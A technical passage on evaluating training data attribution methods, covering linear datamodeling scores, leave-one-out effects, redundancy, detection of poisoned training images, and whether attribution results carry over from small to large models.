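Every nonlinear datamodel lost about half its correlation when a sum of scores replaced its direct predictions. Much of this loss is unavoidable. In an idealized version of the task, a subset succeeds only if it covers all three relations, and 28 of the 70 possible four-group subsets do. The best possible sum counts how many of the six relevant groups are present, and its Pearson correlation with success is only 0.53. An LDS of 0.4 on such a task may be close to the best any set of scores can achieve.

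A version with 12 groups gave lower correlations. The test covered all 220 subsets of three groups, of which only 8 contain all the relations that a given query needs. The tensor-train datamodel had a correlation of 0.16 for direct predictions and 0.03 for summed scores. Most of the ranked subsets could not answer the query, so subset size strongly affects what such a test can detect.

These results come from tasks built to contain strong interactions. The eight-group table also uses a single training seed, and its repetitions differ only in which outcomes the datamodels learned from. Sums can work well on other tasks, as in the logistic regressions of Koh and colleagues, where summed influence estimates ranked the effects of removing groups almost perfectly.

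### Redundancy and poisoned images

Redundancy is the simplest reason that removing single points and removing subsets can give different results. Consider a one-nearest-neighbour classifier in which the query's two closest training examples are identical and labelled "cat", while all the other examples are labelled "dog". Removing any single example leaves the prediction unchanged, so every exact leave-one-out effect is zero, but removing both "cat" examples changes the prediction to "dog".

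About a quarter of random halves of a large dataset contain neither cat. An estimator that gives each cat a score of 1/2 and every other example zero has an LDS of about 0.82, although its predictions for single deletions are wrong. The exact leave-one-out effects are the same for every example, so their LDS is undefined and counts as zero under the rule suggested earlier.

Removing random halves of the data also becomes less informative as the number of copies grows. With $k$ identical copies, adding one matters only if the other $k-1$ are absent. If each of the others is present with probability $t$, the average effect of adding that copy is $(1-t)^{k-1}$.

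| Copies | Effect of removing one from the full data | Average effect in random halves | Average over all subset sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/512 | 1/10 |

Data poisoning can create this kind of redundancy, because an attacker typically plants many similar examples. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, added a small red square to some CIFAR-10 training images and gave them a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model assigned that label to test images with the square. With 50 poisoned images, removing up to half of the training data at random did not change the model's confidence in the wrong label.

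In a version with 20 poisoned images, Lin and colleagues tested whether leave-one-out effects could identify the poison. Influence functions ranked only 2 of the 20 among the top 190 training images. To see whether the approximation caused this, they retrained the network 39 times, each time without one image. The 39 images left out were the 10 with the highest influence scores, the 10 with the lowest, and all the poisoned images not already among them. For many poisoned images, the actual effect was nearly as small as for clean ones. They concluded that even a more precise estimate of the leave-one-out effect would not be enough to find the poison.

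Redundancy is a plausible explanation, but training noise could also have hidden small effects, since the 39 runs apparently included only one for each removed image. The clean images also had extreme influence scores, so they were not a random sample. Repeating the runs with paired seeds would show whether the poisoned images have small but consistent effects. The result would not change the practical conclusion for anyone who can do only one run per deletion.

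Lin and colleagues instead estimated the average marginal effect, which is the average change from adding an example to random subsets of the data. Each subset included 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the data on average. They estimated all the images' effects at once, using a regression that assumes most of them are zero. Using about 2,500 models trained from scratch, the method found 59 percent of the 20 poisoned images on average, and 95 percent of the images it flagged were poisoned. Removing each of the roughly 50,000 training images in turn would have taken about 20 times as many runs.

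In the version with 50 poisoned images, using a mixture of subset sizes identified 54 percent of them, compared with only 3 percent using random halves alone. The mixture used twice as many models, which probably explains only part of the difference. A typical half still contains about 25 poisoned images, so removing one more rarely has an effect. An LDS computed on halves could therefore miss the influence of these images for the same reason that leave-one-out does.

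### When the effect of a single deletion is the wrong target

The exact leave-one-out effect is the right target for deciding whether to delete only one record, and for checking whether an influence function approximates the quantity it was derived to approximate.

The leave-one-out effect is the wrong target for finding every example behind a behaviour, as in the poisoning case. It is also not a fair basis for paying data contributors. If two people supply the same document, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even if the model could not answer a question without at least one of them. Averaging each copy's effect over subsets of many sizes divides the credit between the two contributors. Leave-one-out effects can also be a poor guide to which group of examples to remove, as the boosted-tree experiments showed.

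When the decision is about removing many examples, the test removals should resemble the planned one. Someone planning to discard 5 percent of the data should retrain on random 95 percent subsets. Random halves give about five times as much signal variance, but the results may not apply to a model trained on nearly all the data. If the planned removal targets similar examples, such as everything from one website, some of the test removals should too, because a random removal rarely includes every copy of an example.

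A small benchmark can include both kinds of test. With 200 training examples, single deletions take 201 runs per seed, and 100 random halves add only 100 more. The measured leave-one-out effects can then be scored as an estimator's output would be, by computing their LDS after reducing the noise in both sets of measurements. If this LDS is close to 1, the effects of removing individual examples nearly add up, and a good estimator should pass both tests. If it is low, even an estimator that perfectly predicts the effect of removing each example will get a low LDS.

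## Evidence for models too large to retrain

Subset tests still take hundreds of training runs. Li and colleagues trained 500 copies of GPT-2 small, five on each of 100 random halves of the data, but did not repeat the test on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. At that size, the evidence for an estimator comes from smaller models and from tests that need little or no retraining. Neither measures the effect of removing an example from the large model's training data.

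### Data effects across model sizes

A small model is more informative about a large one if the same data help and harm both. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this by changing the whole training set. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten kinds of data, such as Wikipedia. For each of six test sets, they correlated the small models' losses with the largest model's losses across the ten kinds.

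The losses of a 57-million-parameter model, trained with 175 times less computation than the largest model, generally correlated highly with the largest model's losses. A 40-million-parameter model, trained with 370 times less computation, predicted the largest model's losses well on four test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. On two multiple-choice tests, small models predicted the largest model's losses well even when their own answers were no better than guesses.

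These results provide little evidence about the effect of deleting a single example. If examples from one source help on average and those from another hurt, the difference between the sources can hold in a larger model even if the ranking of examples within each source does not. Each correlation is also computed from only ten points, so a value of 0.9 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98.

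Khaddaj and colleagues tested this more directly in image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores on narrow networks and checked whether the scores predicted the widest network's outputs after it was retrained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well the TRAK scores predict those outputs, fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. Both LDS values are low, however, and they warn that LDS might fall more for more accurate estimators when the model size changes.

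The type of model can matter more than its size. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed TRAK scores on one model and compared them with 50 retrainings of a separate target model. The tasks were telling cats from dogs, generating piano music and modelling Wikipedia text.

| Target | Model used for the scores | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
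|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same model | 1 | 0.46 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
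| GPT-2 | Small GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Training the substitute models to imitate the target's outputs made little difference. Exact leave-one-out effects in a convex model can show whether an estimator works as intended, but the logistic regression result shows that they are a poor guide to which images influence a neural network trained on the same data.

Both studies test whether scores from one model predict another model's behaviour. Someone choosing an estimator needs to know instead whether the method that performs best on a small model also performs best on a large one. The evidence for this comes from tests that do not require retraining.

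### Finding wrong labels

Tests with planted wrong labels usually rank the training examples by self-influence, which is the predicted change in an example's loss when that example is removed from training. The test result is the share of wrong labels near the top of the ranking. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran this test with 10 percent of the labels changed. They also ranked the original MNIST images and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

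The earlier baseline of sorting examples by training loss can also do well on this test if the model has not memorized its data, even though the sorted order cannot predict which queries deleting an example would help or harm.

Zhang and colleagues flipped a tenth of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples and found that TRAK, TracIn and influence functions all detected the wrong labels more often than chance, even when computed on networks with random parameters. They also had positive LDS values on such networks, and TRAK's LDS on GPT-2 was slightly higher before fine-tuning on the target data (0.18) than after (0.16). A low positive score on either test is therefore weak evidence that an estimator has captured what a particular model learned.

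### Retrieving the same class or an identical example

Kazuaki Hanawa and colleagues proposed two simpler checks in 2021. The identical class test requires the most influential training example to belong to the class the model predicts for the query. The identical instance test uses a query that copies a training example. If the model classifies the query correctly, the original should be the most influential example.

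In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard reject both checks. A classifier learns what a cat looks like partly from images without cats, so the most influential example may belong to the other class. The identical instance test fails because removing a training example far from the decision boundary may change little, while removing a different example near the boundary can move the boundary and change the prediction for the first one. They argue that the test is valid only for a model that memorizes all its training examples.

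The three-point regression from earlier is an exact counterexample. For a query that copies (1,1), deleting (1,1) from the training data raises the squared loss by 0.033, while deleting (2,2) raises it by 0.198, six times as much. An estimator that predicted both effects perfectly would rank (2,2) above (1,1) and so fail the identical instance test.

Simple methods can also pass these tests without predicting any deletion effects. Returning any training example with the predicted label passes the identical class test, and ranking examples by the cosine similarity of their inputs passes the identical instance test.

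K and Søgaard prefer to test whether estimators find poisoned images. They added a trigger pattern to 100 images of the digit 0, labelled them as 1s, and averaged each method's scores over 20 models. Every method identified the poison on MNIST, but on the handwritten letters of CoMNIST only two versions of TracIn and the cosine similarity of gradients did. This is a reasonable test for someone looking for poison. However, a program that only recognizes the trigger would pass it, and exact leave-one-out effects can fail it when many poisoned images have the same effect, since removing one may change little.

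### Retrieving the document that states a fact

A common test for language models is to prompt the model for a fact and check whether the training documents that state it appear near the top of the influence ranking. Recall at $k$ is the share of those documents that appear in the first $k$ results. The mean reciprocal rank is the average across prompts of 1 divided by the position of the first correct document, so a prompt scores 0.25 if its first correct document is in fourth place.

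A search for shared words can score well because the question and the document often use the same names and phrases. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, paraphrases facts to reduce this overlap, but a search based on meaning can still score well. *DataDignity* trains a retrieval model to match responses with documents. Its recall at 10, averaged across nine language models, was 52.2 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for the best existing retrieval method. Such a system is useful for finding a source, but it can succeed without predicting the effect of deleting that source.

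Retrieval tests can also differ from leave-one-out effects when several documents state the same fact. Each of those documents is a correct answer in the test, even if deleting any one of them would change nothing.

The Bergson library includes a test, based on its synthetic facts, of how well an attribution method retrieves training data that logically entail the fact in the query. The test reports recall at $k$ and mean reciprocal rank. Bergson's *Evaluation* page rightly calls it a proxy, since a document can entail a fact without being the reason the model knows it. A related experiment in Bergson's *Experiment Walkthroughs* uses queries written in a different style from the training data, so that methods have to match content instead of style.

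The paper on *Bergson* reports retraining tests of four methods but no scores for them on the synthetic facts. With 400 retrainings of GPT-2 and 50 queries, the LDS was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, which stores compressed gradients. Running both the retraining test and the synthetic-fact test on the same small model would show whether they rank the methods in the same order.

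### Taking one training step on the retrieved examples

The tail-patch score, which Tyler Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes closer to a causal test. The procedure is:

1. Use an attribution method to find the $k$ training examples with the highest scores for a query.
2. Starting from the final model, take one training step on those examples.
3. Measure how much the probability of the query's target text rises.

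Chang and colleagues took a separate step for each example and averaged the results. Li and colleagues instead put all $k$ examples into a single batch, with $k=8$ for OLMo-3-7B and $k=48$ for Apertus-70B. They also tuned the learning rate by hand for each model, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

The test measures the effect of training further on an example instead of removing it, and these effects can differ greatly when the data contain copies. As in the derivation of TracIn, a small step of ordinary gradient descent on the retrieved examples raises the query's log-probability roughly in proportion to the dot products of their gradients with the query's gradient. The exact gradient dot product would therefore be the best possible score on this test, even where it predicts deletion effects poorly.

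Li and colleagues tested whether the tail-patch score agrees with retraining by computing both it and the LDS for several methods and settings on GPT-2 small. They report a strong linear relationship and conclude that the tail-patch score can be used in place of the LDS on large models. RepSim, which ranks examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations, deviated most from this trend. They suspect that this is because RepSim does not use gradients, so it does not select for the examples that would change the parameters most in one step.

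Given that exception, the trend supports using the tail-patch score to choose between settings of a gradient method, but gives less support for using it to compare gradient methods with other kinds of method. Many of the points in the comparison are different settings of the same method, and stronger compression probably lowers both scores. For example, LoGRA's LDS fell from 0.31 to 0.14 as Li and colleagues compressed the gradients more.

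The same experiments offer some evidence on whether rankings of estimators hold across model sizes. The table gives each method's best result.

| Method | GPT-2 small, LDS | OLMo-3-7B, tail-patch (%) | Apertus-70B, tail-patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.010 | 0.144 | Not tested |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.411 | Not tested |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.177 |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 0.986 | 0.391 |

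The methods rank in the same order in every column, which is encouraging, but the gaps between them vary. The dot product's score was 18 percent of LoGRA's on GPT-2 small and 75 percent on OLMo-3-7B. The change of test could explain this, since a single training step favours dot products. But the model changed too, and the table cannot separate the two effects. Computing tail-patch scores for the same methods on both models would remove the difference in test.

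### Whether settings carry over

An estimator can also do worse on a large model because its settings no longer suit the model. Wang and colleagues varied the hyperparameters of six methods, using 50 retrained models for each score. The threefold gain from increased damping mentioned earlier was for a version of the influence function that uses conjugate gradients. The choice of checkpoint also mattered, since computing scores after the fifth epoch worked best for a small network on MNIST but poorly for a ResNet-9 trained on images of cats and dogs.

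The effect of projection size also depends on damping. TRAK did badly with 8,192 projected dimensions and little damping, apparently because more dimensions bring the matrix closer to singular. With enough damping, the larger projection gave better results than smaller ones. Someone who chose the damping on a small projection and then enlarged the projection could wrongly conclude that more dimensions worsen the results.

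These results are good evidence against copying settings from one task to another, but they do not isolate the effect of model size because the datasets and architectures also differed.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the damping on the target model without retraining. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's output on a query, and let $F$ be the average outer product of the training gradients, which replaces the Hessian. For damping $\lambda$, compute

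$$t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}Fg,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}}.$$

Then choose the $\lambda$ for which the average of $\xi$ over a set of queries is closest to 0.5.

Suppose $F$ has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the query's squared gradient is 99 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Without damping, $\xi$ is 0.20, because the flat direction has a large effect on $t_3$. $\xi$ rises to 0.50 at $\lambda=0.02$ and 0.96 at $\lambda=0.1$. The rule selects 0.02, which reduces the estimated parameter change by two thirds in the flat direction but hardly affects it in the steep one.

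The target of 0.5 was chosen empirically, and 0.4 or 0.6 worked about as well. Across six combinations of data, model and projection size, the rule generally did much better than no damping and was often close to the best value. The largest models in these tests were a ResNet-9 and a music transformer, so applying the rule to large language models is an extrapolation. The rule is also designed to produce a high LDS, and predicting single deletions may require different damping.

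Memory limits can make the best settings from a small model unusable on a large one. LoGRA's LDS of 0.31 on GPT-2 small came from gradients compressed to 36,864 numbers for the largest layers. On OLMo-3-7B, Li and colleagues could keep only about 2,750 numbers for the largest layer. The closest GPT-2 setting, with 2,304 numbers, had an LDS of 0.14. A small benchmark should therefore test the level of compression that the large model will need, as well as the best-scoring setting.

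Some approximation errors can be measured directly on the large model. LoRIF stores a rank-one approximation of each layer's gradient. In the attention layers, this kept 38 percent of the gradient's squared size in GPT-2 small, 39 percent in OLMo-3-7B and 74 percent in Apertus-70B. The check used 1,000 gradients per model and required no retraining. By this measure, the approximation was no worse on the larger models, but the check does not measure how much the lost part matters for predicting the effects of deleting training data.

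### Retraining once or twice

Fine-tuning a large model once or twice is often feasible even when hundreds of runs are not. *Bergson* describes a retraining check on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity-related text. It uses MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved the model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10 percent.

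This is direct evidence that the scores identified an influential group in a large model. It does not test the ranking within the group or show whether MAGIC missed other influential tokens. Random removal is also a weak baseline, because a simple filter for biology terms might find many of the same tokens. A third run that removed the filter's top 10 percent would show how much the attribution method improves on the filter.
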